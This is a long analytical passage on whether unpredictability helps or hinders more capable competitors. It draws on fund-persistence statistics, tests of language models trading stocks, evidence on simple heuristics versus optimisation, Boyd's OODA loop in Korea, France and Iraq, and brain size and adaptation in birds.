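Studies that check whether the same funds win repeatedly are less informative than they look. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) presents it as striking that no fund for medium-sized companies in the top quarter in 2021 was still there five years later. If this means staying in the top quarter every year, chance alone would leave only one fund in 256. Even a manager with an information ratio of 0.5, which is good by professional standards, has only a 16 per cent chance of beating the benchmark five years running.

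S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that funds stayed in the top half for five years less often than chance would suggest. It took this as evidence of luck, but if only luck were involved, the rate should be close to chance. A lower rate suggests that something reverses the rankings. For example, a fund that holds large companies might rank high one year and low the next, when small companies do better.

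The investment writer Michael Mauboussin calls one reason for these results the *paradox of skill*. As competitors improve, they often become more alike in skill, so luck accounts for more of the differences in their results. Suppose luck and skill each contribute a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to funds' yearly returns. Skill then accounts for half the variance, and a manager one standard deviation above average in skill beats an average one in 76 per cent of years. If skill's contribution shrinks to 1.25 points, skill accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance, and the better manager wins in 57 per cent of years.

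Luck is no greater in the second case. The gap between the managers has shrunk because they are more nearly equal in skill, so the paradox doesn't show that unpredictability would hold back a competitor who is far better than the rest. A program easily beat the best Stratego players, even though the margins between those players were thin, and Medallion made a fortune in markets where most professionals couldn't beat an index.

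### Language models as traders

Researchers have recently asked whether a language model could be such a competitor. Wang gave six models $100,000 each in simulations of the US stock market's rise in 2026, its slow fall in 2022, and its crash and recovery in 2020. After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and news for 56 large companies and chose what to buy or sell. It could hold at most ten stocks and could not bet on a price falling.

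Such tests can easily reward a model for information it should not have. Many match news to prices by date alone, so a model can trade at the day's closing price on a headline that came out that evening. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and bet on a fall after bad news. It earned 0.32 per cent per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, but lost 0.067 per cent when it traded at the next opening price after each headline appeared. Models may also have learned the outcomes in training. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked stocks by how they had moved in 2022, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual one. For the period after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was consistent with zero.

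With safeguards against such leaks, none of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant gain from choosing stocks. In the median run, 78 per cent of the return came from exposure to the market and to broad types of stock, such as fast-growing companies. On average, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile against random choices from the same industry on the same day, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. Five of the models tended to buy the stocks with the most positive news, but the news scores had a correlation of 0.004 with returns over the next five days. Even if that correlation were real, an investor would need 250,000 independent bets a year to reach a ratio of 2 under the fundamental law.

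Other tests give similar results. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) ran ten models on Chinese stocks over more than two years, and according to Wang, most of what they earned also came from market and style exposure. In a 50-day test with live prices, *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models with high scores on general benchmarks did not necessarily trade better, and success in one market did not carry over to others. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that results depended more on the software built around a model than on the model itself. Rankings from short tests are unreliable, though. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was 8.7 points.

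Wang's models were small or medium-sized, so stronger ones might do better. The test would also have trouble detecting a small edge. In the 2026 period, a model made about 43 rounds of decisions and held at most ten stocks, which gives at most about 430 bets. A correlation of 0.02 would be enough for an excellent fund that could bet 10,000 times, but with 430 bets the fundamental law gives a ratio of only about 0.4. Researchers normally want a ratio of about 2 before ruling out luck. Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because every run covers the same 56 companies in the same three periods.

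## When simple rules beat sophisticated models

An investor who has no idea which assets will do best can divide the money equally among them. This takes no skill, yet researchers have found it hard to beat with methods that took decades to develop. If simple rules do as well as sophisticated models whenever the future is uncertain, a smarter strategist gains little from being able to build the models, and unpredictability narrows their advantage.

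### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose that a forecaster fits a model to past data, and imagine repeating this with many fresh samples from the same source. The average squared error of a new forecast then has three parts:

$$E\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the gap between a model's average forecast and the true average of what it forecasts. Variance measures how much the forecasts change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that nobody could have foreseen. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) explain in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that giving a model more adjustable parameters tends to reduce its bias but raise its variance.

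For example, a chain of shops wants to forecast each shop's weekly sales of a product. The shops' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 units around the chain's average, and each shop's sales vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 20. A crude rule is to forecast the chain's average for every shop, which typically gives a squared bias of 5², or 25. A more flexible method is to forecast each shop's own average over the past $n$ weeks, which has no bias but a variance of 20²/$n$.

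| Weeks of data | Error from the chain's average | Error from the shop's own average | Error from the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 20 |
| 16 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 64 | 25 | 6.25 | 5 |

Noise adds another 400 to every figure. The flexible method needs more than 16 weeks of data to beat the crude one. After $n$ weeks, a blend that gives the shop's own average a weight of $n/(n+16)$ beats both, but to calculate that weight the forecaster has to know how much the shops differ and how noisy their sales are.

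Suppose each shop's true level drifts by about 2 units a week but tends to return to the chain's average, so that the levels stay as spread out as before. Old sales figures are now misleading, and a shop's own average does worse than the chain's however many weeks it covers. The best possible forecast gives more weight to recent weeks and stays closer to the chain's average. Even with unlimited data, its error is 20, compared with 25 for the crude rule. In the stable chain, 64 weeks of data were enough to cut the error to 5. With noise included, the total error is 420 for the best forecast and 425 for the crude rule, a difference of about 1 per cent.

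### Dividing the money equally

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the best balance between average return and risk. His method requires the expected return and variance of each asset and the correlation between every pair. For 25 assets, investors have to estimate 350 numbers, typically from 60 or 120 months of returns, while splitting the money equally among the assets requires no estimates.

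DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Each model used the previous 120 months to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and chose again. The main measure was the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the information ratio with a safe asset as the benchmark. No model did consistently better than equal division. These are some of the results for Markowitz's original method:

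| Assets | Markowitz with hindsight | Markowitz using only past data | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, plus four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The hindsight column shows that optimising would have been very valuable to an investor with perfect estimates. But small errors in the estimates cause huge errors in the portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues give the example of two assets that each return 8 per cent a year on average, with equal risk and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor instead estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, Markowitz's method puts 635 per cent of the money in that asset and bets 535 per cent against the second.

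How much data would the method need? If the investor has to estimate only the expected returns, it beats equal division on average once the number of months $M$ satisfies

$$M > \frac{N}{S_*^2 - S_e^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of assets, $S_*$ is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and $S_e$ is that of equal division. For US stocks, DeMiguel and colleagues use ratios of 0.15 and 0.12. With 25 assets, the answer is 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months, which is 257 years. Having to estimate the correlations as well makes it a little longer. The version published in 2009, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, gives around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

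The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularised the larger figure as "about five hundred years", but Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the academic research behind the story is less clear-cut. One complication is that the wait depends on how much better the best portfolio is than equal division. If the best portfolio had a ratio of 0.40 and equal division had 0.20, the same formula would give 208 months. Equal division is therefore hardest to beat when the best possible portfolio is only slightly better.

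### Whether the comparison was fair

In *It's All in the Timing*, Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) blame the result largely on the research design, which concentrated on portfolios with poorly estimated inputs and extreme amounts of trading. In their tests, optimisation often beat equal division, although trading costs could wipe out the gain. They also devised two methods that trade much less and beat equal division even when trading costs were high. Both methods ignore the correlations between assets, so the improvement came partly from estimating fewer things.

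Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that optimised portfolios did badly because they used recent returns as forecasts. A lucky decade would make an asset look like a good investment for ever. With estimates from longer periods, they found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. In a short article with the same title, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) object that the case for equal division implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless. DeMiguel and colleagues did not claim this. They recommended equal division as a benchmark, not as a way to invest, and concluded that investors need better estimates.

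Optimisers have done better on more recent data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with returns up to 2023. In 72 comparisons of Sharpe ratios, the alternatives beat equal division by a statistically significant margin 19 times, compared with 5 in the original study. At the significance level they used, luck alone would produce about seven such wins. They suggest that higher market volatility explains the change.

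More data helped too. For portfolios of US industries, Markowitz's method had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.06 when it used the latest 120 months of data. When it used all the data available at each date, the ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.22 for equal division. But no method performed best on every dataset and measure.

An investor can also combine the two approaches, as in the shop example. Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2023) study how best to do this in *On the Combination of Naive and Mean-Variance Portfolio Strategies*. In *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025), the same researchers choose how many assets to hold before optimising, since each extra asset adds an opportunity but also more numbers to estimate. Their smaller portfolios outperformed optimised portfolios of all the available assets.

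Allen, Lizieri and Satchell claimed in 2019 that even slight forecasting skill is enough to beat equal division, according to *Comment on Allen, Lizieri and Satchell* (Michaud, Esch and Michaud, 2019). This is plausible, because the 14 models used only past returns, whereas professional traders look for an advantage in other information.

### The case for heuristics

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that people can be more accurate when they use a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information. A rule with nothing to estimate has no variance, so it can have some bias and still be more accurate than a model that must be estimated from data. Many psychologists and economists instead treat heuristics as a way to save effort by giving up accuracy.

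One of their examples is *take-the-best*. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule checks the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. If only one does, the person picks that city and ignores everything else. If the clue doesn't separate them, the person moves to the next most reliable one. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 datasets against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression was more accurate on the cases used to fit the two methods, with 77 per cent correct to 75, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, with 71 per cent to 68.

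Sometimes a heuristic ignores information without adding bias. Suppose the correct weights of four yes-or-no clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first clue favours one city, the other three can't outweigh it, because their weights add up to only 7. Take-the-best then always makes the same choice as the full calculation. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last three clues can outweigh the first, so the rule will sometimes be wrong.

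Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore don't claim that heuristics always win. Much of their programme, which they call the study of *ecological rationality*, is about which environments suit which rules. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that complex methods do best in stable situations, such as chess and Go, and simple ones when conditions can change unexpectedly. They cite a finding that economists did better than simple rules at forecasting stable quantities, such as government spending, but worse at forecasting volatile ones, such as interest rates.

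### Last week's flu against Google

Google Flu Trends is the best-known test of this idea. Google's researchers picked 45 variables from 50 million search queries to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was for flu. They trained their model on data from 2003 to 2007. It closely matched the official figures over the next year but missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Google then expanded it to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut the service down in 2015.

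Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with the rule that this week's flu figure will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. A regression on last week's figure did about as well as the rule.

The official agency revises its figures after publishing them, so forecasters at the time could not have used the final numbers. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the initial reports, for the weeks in which they were available, the rule's error rose to 0.27 and Google's to 0.42. The regression did slightly better than the rule, with an error of 0.24. The test therefore gives stronger support for basing forecasts on last week's figure than for leaving that figure unadjusted.

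In a related objection, the economist Jennifer Castle asks in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* whether the rule won because it was simple or because it adapted quickly. Google's model relied on a relationship between searches and illness that changed, for instance when news reports made healthy people search for flu. A complicated model that also used the latest official figure could have adapted just as fast.

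David Lazer and colleagues had already tested such a combination in 2014. Over the period they studied, the average error was 0.486 percentage points for Google's estimates, 0.311 for a model based on earlier official reports, and 0.232 for the two combined. So the searches did contain useful information, but Google's model made poor use of it.

### How the forecasting competitions changed

Single contests like this one can mislead, because a researcher can choose the opponent. Since the late 1970s the statistician Spyros Makridakis has run broader tests, in which forecasters predict the withheld final values of many data series. In 1979 he and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods beat complex ones across 111 series. The Theta method won M3, the third of the later contests. Other researchers then showed that it was nearly the same as a standard weighted average of past values with a trend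 added.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite M4, held in 2018, as another result of this kind, but the winning method wasn't simple. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won by combining a traditional smoothing formula for each series with a neural network that learned from many series at once. His error was nearly 10 per cent lower than that of the organisers' benchmark, an average of three simple methods. However, all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark.

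A machine-learning method won M5 in 2020. The task was to forecast sales at Walmart, and the data covered thousands of related products and shops. A model could learn patterns from all of them together, which reduces variance in the same way as using the chain's average in the shop example. The winner's error was about 22 per cent lower than that of the best simple benchmark, a standard formula, but only 7.5 per cent of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark. Sophisticated methods had therefore widened the gap between forecasters. The winning entry also used a simple rule in its last step, giving several models' forecasts equal weight, much like dividing money equally.

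The M6 competition dealt with financial markets, a much noisier field. Entrants forecast how 100 stocks and funds would rank against one another and chose investments. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that they found it very hard to forecast relative performance or to beat the market consistently. Their forecasts also had only a limited connection with their investments. Combining many people's forecasts helped.

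The tasks changed along with the methods, so the order of these results doesn't show that sophisticated methods improved until 2020 and then stopped. M5 had many related series and regular shopping patterns, while M6 required forecasts of prices that traders had already tried to predict.

### Complexity without the variance

Modern machine learning complicates the idea that more parameters mean more variance. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou forecast the US stock market from 15 economic variables, using models with up to 12,000 parameters and as little as 12 months of data at a time. They found that larger models gave investors better results than smaller ones, although the usual advice would be to avoid a model with so many parameters and so little data.

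In their explanation, a model with as many parameters as months usually has only one set of coefficients that fits the past exactly, and some of those coefficients may be enormous. With thousands more parameters, infinitely many sets fit, and the method can use the one with the smallest coefficients. Variance therefore rises as the number of parameters approaches 12, then falls as it grows further.

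Stefan Nagel objected in 2025 that the model in the main example had learned very little. With only 12 months of data, its forecast is a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns. The largest weights go to the months in which the economic variables were most like today's, usually the most recent ones. The model therefore buys after the market has risen, which is a simple, well-known strategy called momentum. Nagel argued that it would do this even in a market where rises tended to be followed by falls. If he is right, the complicated model succeeded by following a simple rule. Kelly and Malamud have since defended their result.

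Other evidence for complex models in finance may also be fragile. A May 2026 paper by Kristian-Alexander Janisch and colleagues retested neural networks and a simpler statistical method that had earlier succeeded at choosing stocks. According to CXO Advisory's *Evidence-based investing research*, the gains shrank in recent data, especially after 2020, and came mostly from small stocks that are hard to trade. The retest left out trading costs, which would reduce the gains further.

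General-purpose forecasting models avoid the shortage of data in a different way. Chronos, which Amazon released in 2024, trains on a large collection of series from many fields. It then forecasts a new series without fitting any of its millions of parameters to it, so a short or noisy history can't distort them. This gives it some of the stability of a simple rule with less of the bias. Its developers found that it often did about as well on unfamiliar datasets as models trained specifically on them. As with tests of language models on old stock prices, though, developers have to make sure that the training data doesn't include the answers.

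### What it takes to choose a rule

Simple rules often win when data are scarce, when conditions change quickly or when even the best forecast would be only slightly better. The evidence does not support a broader claim, such as that intelligence is useless. The combined flu forecast and the winners of M4 and M5 show that extra ability can still help a lot.

Choosing a simple rule can take intelligence. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried forecasting each week's flu from the same week a year earlier. This is as simple as using last week's figure, but its average error was 0.73 percentage points, which is nearly four times the error from using last week's figure and worse than Google's. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm predicted that only customers who had bought something in the past nine months would buy again, a cutoff they chose from experience. Their rule made fewer mistakes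 than a standard statistical model.

Choosing the rule with the best record isn't always safe. Katsikopoulos and colleagues praise the historian Allan Lichtman's checklist, which adds up simple facts about the party in power, for correctly predicting every US presidential election from 1984 to 2016. But if 500 commentators each used a different rule that was no better than a coin toss, the chance that at least one would get all nine elections right would be 62 per cent. Lichtman's checklist has reasons behind it, so its record may not have been luck, but it picked the wrong winner in 2024.

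Even if long-range planning comes down to heuristics for a superhuman AI, as some people argue, the AI could still be better at finding good heuristics and noticing when they stop working. How long that advantage lasted would depend on whether its rivals could copy the rules. For example, anyone can divide money equally after hearing about it once, so the person who thought of it first has no lasting advantage.

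## Confusing an opponent by deciding faster

Simple rules tend to do well when conditions change unexpectedly. In a fight, one side can cause such changes on purpose, hoping its opponent's plans will stop working before the opponent notices. Military writers have built a theory around this idea. They argue that a better competitor should create unpredictability, which is a bold version of the view that unpredictability widens a smarter strategist's advantage.

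### Boyd's loop

After retiring from the US Air Force in 1975, the fighter pilot John Boyd spent much of his time turning his ideas about air combat into briefings on how to win any conflict. He divided what a fighter does into four steps, known by their initials as the *OODA loop*: observe, orient (make sense of what one sees), decide and act.

In his 1987 slides, which Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd advises going through these steps faster than the opponent. By the time the slower side has understood a situation and acted on it, the faster side has changed it. The slower side can't form an accurate picture of events, so it overreacts to some things and underreacts to others until it collapses. The military historian Martin van Creveld compared the loser to a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's.

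Boyd wanted commanders to act quickly, cut the links that let enemy units work together, and vary their actions so that the enemy couldn't find a pattern, much as a poker player mixes bluffs with strong hands.

The US Marine Corps built similar ideas into its doctrine. *Warfighting* (1997), its manual for all Marines, tells them to "generate disorder and use it as a weapon". It also claims that whoever makes and carries out decisions consistently faster gains a large, often decisive advantage. To keep up the pace, commanders tell their subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. More recently, Chun and Whitt (2026), writing for the US Army War College, present Boyd's loop as a way of learning that reduces uncertainty in battle.

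### What a delay costs

Suppose the error in a commander's picture of the battlefield grows at a rate λ, like the error in a forecast of a chaotic system. A commander who takes a time τ to get from observing to acting then acts on an error that has grown by a factor of $e^{\lambda\tau}$. If two sides start with equally good pictures and have cycle times $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, with A the faster, then B acts on an error that is larger by a factor of

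$$e^{\lambda(\tau_B - \tau_A)}.$$

This factor grows with λ, so faster change penalises the slower side more.

Suppose one side takes one minute per decision cycle and the other takes two, and a side's picture of the situation becomes useless once its error has grown 20-fold.

| Error doubles every | Error growth, 1-minute cycle | Error growth, 2-minute cycle | Who has a usable picture |
|---|---|---|---|
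| 4 minutes | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | Both |
| 1 minute | 2-fold | 4-fold | Both |
| 20 seconds | 8-fold | 64-fold | Only the faster side |
| 10 seconds | 64-fold | 4,096-fold | Neither |

As errors double more quickly, the gap between the faster and slower sides first widens and then closes, as it does with two controllers of an unstable system. If the faster side can set the pace, it wants errors to double every 14 to 28 seconds. If they double any faster, it loses track of the situation too. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, points out that Boyd also advised knowing when to slow down.

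The formula leaves out the benefit of taking time to think. If errors double every minute, an extra minute of thought is worthwhile only if it cuts the starting error by more than half. If they double every ten minutes, the cut needs to be more than 7 per cent. Speed decides races between traders partly because they all already know what to do, while a commander often still has to work that out.

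Speed also doesn't correct a wrong orientation. A commander who is convinced that an attack will come from the south may quickly interpret every new report as evidence for it. *Speed versus Quickness*, a post on a blog sympathetic to Boyd, calls this "incestuous amplification". An attacker can try to cause it in an enemy, but according to the post, a side can also inflict it on itself, as in American targeting decisions in drone warfare.

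Finally, physical action takes time. If a unit decides in two minutes and then needs 58 minutes to move, halving its decision time shortens its cycle by less than 2 per cent. A pilot who can change direction within seconds gains much more from deciding faster, so the theory should work best in air combat.

### Sabres and MiGs

Boyd's best-known example was the Korean War. The US Air Force claimed that its F-86 Sabres had shot down ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost. This puzzled Boyd, because the MiG could climb and accelerate better than the Sabre. He concluded that the Sabre's bubble canopy let its pilots see more and that its hydraulic controls let them change manoeuvres sooner, so they completed their decision loops faster.

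In *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Robinson shows that the ratio was probably much lower, using estimates from historians including Kenneth Werrell, Thomas McKelvey Cleaver, and Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson.

| Estimate | MiG-15s destroyed per Sabre lost |
|---|---|
| US Air Force after the war | 10 |
| Werrell | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

The dispute isn't over. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* still gives a ratio of about 8 to 1, but attributes it to the Americans' better training rather than faster decisions.

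Dildy and Thompson's figures support that explanation. They estimate that the Sabres destroyed 1.4 MiGs per loss against two elite Soviet divisions, but 9.1 against all other opponents. The Sabre had its bubble canopy in both cases, so the quality of the enemy's pilots seems to have mattered a great deal. But the elite divisions left in early 1952, and the later Sabres had more responsive controls than the early model, so some of the improvement may have come from the feature that Boyd emphasised.

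A defender of Boyd could also reply that good pilots win because they go through the loop faster. This may be true, but a kill ratio can't confirm it. Someone would have to measure how long the pilots on each side took to notice, decide and act.

Other MiG losses had little to do with which pilot decided faster. Some American pilots waited above Chinese airfields and attacked MiGs taking off or landing. The Russian historian Igor Seidov attributes almost half the losses of two Soviet divisions between January and August 1952 to such attacks. MiGs could also go into a dangerous spin at very high speed, and some crashed without a Sabre firing at them. Robinson blames a design flaw for the spins, but a pilot who lost control while trying to shake off a Sabre would also fit Boyd's account.

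The kill ratio is also a poor measure of whether each side achieved its goals. The MiG pilots' job was to stop bombers, which they could do while avoiding the Sabres. China also accepted losses to give combat experience to as many pilots as possible.

Robinson accepted the 10-to-1 ratio in *The Blind Strategist*, his 2021 book attacking Boyd, but now corrects that mistake. He still considers the loop useful, but not as an explanation of the air war in Korea. Boyd once told a critic that the idea came from test flights of the YF-16 and YF-17 prototypes, not from Korea. If so, the lower ratio takes away the theory's most popular example, but the theory was not originally based on that example.

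### France in 1940

Boyd's slides also cite Germany's defeat of France in six weeks. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argues that both countries had solid armies and sound plans, and that many German generals expected a disaster. He thinks the outcome depended on how well each side could carry out and improvise plans amid confusion. If he is right, the campaign tests Boyd's theory better than a contest between a brilliant plan and a foolish one would.

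Events at Sedan fit the theory well. German infantry crossed the River Meuse there on 13 May. That evening, French troops near the village of Bulson fled after false reports of German tanks, though none had yet crossed the river. French commanders wanted to counterattack that night but did not attack until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing. France may have lost its best chance to close the gap because of this delay of a few hours.

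But the speed of the advance unsettled the Germans too. Senior commanders feared that the tanks had exposed their flanks, and halted them more than once. The halt outside Dunkirk that began on 24 May helped more than 330,000 Allied soldiers escape by sea.

In his book, Robinson questions the evidence behind Boyd's admiration for the German army. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Blind Strategist*, he argues that German generals misled Boyd by flattering their own army after the war, and that Boyd didn't revise his theory when the truth emerged. Robinson also thinks the American doctrine Boyd influenced emphasised manoeuvre too much and destroying enemy forces too little. The reviewer finds some of these arguments strong and others weak.

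A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly criticises Robinson for relying heavily on the interpretations of Boyd's follower William Lind, and for counting any destruction of enemy forces as attrition, however an army achieves it. According to the Marine Corps manual, manoeuvre warfare often means destroying a large part of selected enemy units, which gives some support to the second criticism.

Boyd's defenders also argue that his critics oversimplify his ideas. In *Science, Strategy and War*, the Dutch officer and scholar Frans Osinga presents Boyd's work as a theory of learning and adaptation in which orientation matters more than raw speed. But *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* says that Boyd was still describing a simple sequence of four steps in 1989 and drew a more complicated diagram only in the 1990s, so critics of the simple version are criticising something he taught. The later version,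 with feedback between the steps, is more realistic but harder to test, because almost any victory can be credited to better orientation.

### Iraq in 1991

When an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, commanders and news presenters said that it had got inside the enemy's decision cycle. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, calculates that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory. But he also shows that in the key battles it won, the coalition attacked the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, head-on and from the direction they expected, rather than outmanoeuvring them.

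He examines one of these battles, 73 Easting, in detail. An American cavalry regiment advanced through a sandstorm towards an Iraqi brigade, whose observation posts gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, many Iraqi crews seem to have taken the first explosions for another air raid and run to their shelters, leaving their tanks empty. By the time the crews returned, the Americans had destroyed dozens of vehicles. One American unit, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

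The crews were acting on outdated information, as Boyd's theory predicts. Biddle, however, argues that American skill and technology made Iraqi mistakes exceptionally damaging. Thermal sights let American gunners find targets through the sandstorm, and their shells went straight through the loose sand the Iraqis had piled around their tanks. But thermal sights can't detect a tank properly dug in below ground level, and the shells can't penetrate enough solid earth to destroy it. A one-word radio message would have been enough to warn the brigade. Even without one, its commander could have treated an observation post's silence as an alarm.

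Biddle therefore argues that skill and technology multiply each other's effects. At the US Army's National Training Center, American units with the same advanced tanks almost always lost mock battles to a skilled opponent simulating a force with Iraq's type of tank. Computer simulations of 73 Easting instead kept the Americans' skill but gave them less advanced technology. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) reports that American losses in these simulations were about ten times higher than in the real battle. The figure may exaggerate the importance of technology, because the simulated Iraqis fought as well as Americans apart from two specific mistakes.

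Others explain the war differently. Daryl Press argues that either skill or technology would have been enough for a one-sided victory, while Thomas Keaney emphasises air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credit the coalition's better situational awareness, which comes closest to Boyd's view. Biddle rejects all three explanations. If he is right, surprise can greatly widen the gap between two armies, but the weaker one can prevent much of the damage with a fairly simple precaution.

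### Whether confusion stays on one side

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word *friction* for everything that makes simple tasks difficult in war, such as bad weather, fear, lost messages and exhausted soldiers. Boyd complained that Clausewitz had looked for ways to overcome friction but never considered increasing the enemy's.

The Marine Corps wants to do both but recognises that the two aims can conflict. In *Warfighting*, it acknowledges that each part of a force can create disorder for friendly units as well as the enemy, and that manoeuvre warfare is particularly disorderly. At 73 Easting, Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle, and the Americans apparently destroyed another by mistake.

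Creating disorder can still be worthwhile if the other side recovers more slowly. Suppose each surprise confuses one side for a minute and the other for three. If surprises come every ten minutes, the two sides understand the situation 90 and 70 per cent of the time. If they come every four minutes, the figures are 75 and 25 per cent. Both sides are worse off, but the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 50. A commander who creates disorder in the mistaken belief that their own side recovers faster would be helping the enemy.

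Confusion is easier to limit to the enemy when it comes from disrupting something only the enemy relies on, such as a particular headquarters or radio network. Technology can also make a shared problem one-sided, as thermal sights did with the sandstorm. Confusion caused by moving fast is harder to limit to the enemy, because the attacker's own units can lose touch with one another, or with commanders who no longer understand what is happening at the front.

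The weaker side can also benefit from confusing its opponent. Boyd's examples include the outnumbered Mongols and the Spanish and Russian guerrillas who fought Napoleon. To help defeat him, the guerrillas only had to stop a larger army from controlling the countryside, which was easier than controlling it themselves. The rival who pushes a chaotic system away from its target also has the easier task. Deliberate disorder can therefore narrow a stronger competitor's advantage.

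### Computers in the loop

A computer can go through the loop far faster than a person, but this helps only if it correctly interprets what it observes. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, shot down the jet and killed both airmen.

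In a simulated dogfight contest held in 2020 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. But the simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which real sensors can't do. The program also made close head-on attacks that safety rules forbid in training. Its win shows what quick reactions and accurate shooting can achieve with nearly perfect information, but doesn't show how well they work when the information is misleading.

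In September 2023, programs flew the X-62A, a converted F-16 with safety pilots on board, in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16. DARPA reported that the flights were safe but didn't publish who won, so the flights don't show whether the programs made better decisions than the human pilot.

The US Air Force has also tested programs that suggest plans of attack. In 2025 trials, the programs produced plans within seconds, while officers took about 15 minutes. Major General Robert Claude said that the programs offered more options, but that not all of their plans were workable. The Air Force reported that in a later trial, the best programs' plans were workable about twice as often as the officers'. That comparison counted only the best programs, and no real enemy was trying to mislead them.

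## Whether larger brains and higher ability help more when conditions change

A commander who deliberately creates disorder is betting that their own side will adapt to it faster. Biologists, psychologists and economists have tested whether more capable individuals, or species, adapt better. They check whether the gap in performance between the more and less capable grows when conditions change. In most of these studies, the change is something like a hard winter, a new rule or a new kind of seed, rather than an opponent's attempt to mislead.

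### What a large brain costs

A brain uses a lot of energy for its weight, and animals with large brains take longer to grow up and have fewer young. According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, a large brain makes up for these disadvantages by letting an animal invent responses to unfamiliar conditions, such as switching to a new food when the usual one runs out.

Suppose the population of a large-brained species grows by 10 per cent in an ordinary year and shrinks by 10 per cent in a bad one. A small-brained species has more young, so it grows by 30 per cent in an ordinary year but loses half its numbers in a bad one.

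| Share of years that are bad | Long-run growth per year, large-brained | Long-run growth per year, small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 3.6% | −2.4% |
| 40% | 1.5% | −11.3% |

The large brain gives a net advantage once more than about 22 per cent of years are bad. When 30 per cent are bad, the small-brained species still has a higher average yearly gain, 6 per cent against 4 per cent for the large-brained species. Its population shrinks over time anyway because yearly changes compound, and its losses in bad years more than cancel its gains in good ones.

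This holds only if a flexible animal can find something to eat in a bad year. If food is so scarce that no change in behaviour helps, both species lose half their numbers, and the large brain uses energy without improving survival.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

People have often released birds far from their native range, and many of the releases failed, which gives biologists a rough natural experiment. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 introductions and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves.

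Researchers have to allow for body size because bigger animals generally have bigger brains. In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017) worked out the usual relationship between brain and body size from 2,062 species. By their formula, a 500-gram bird should have a brain of about 3.3 grams. Crows of roughly that weight have brains more than twice as heavy.

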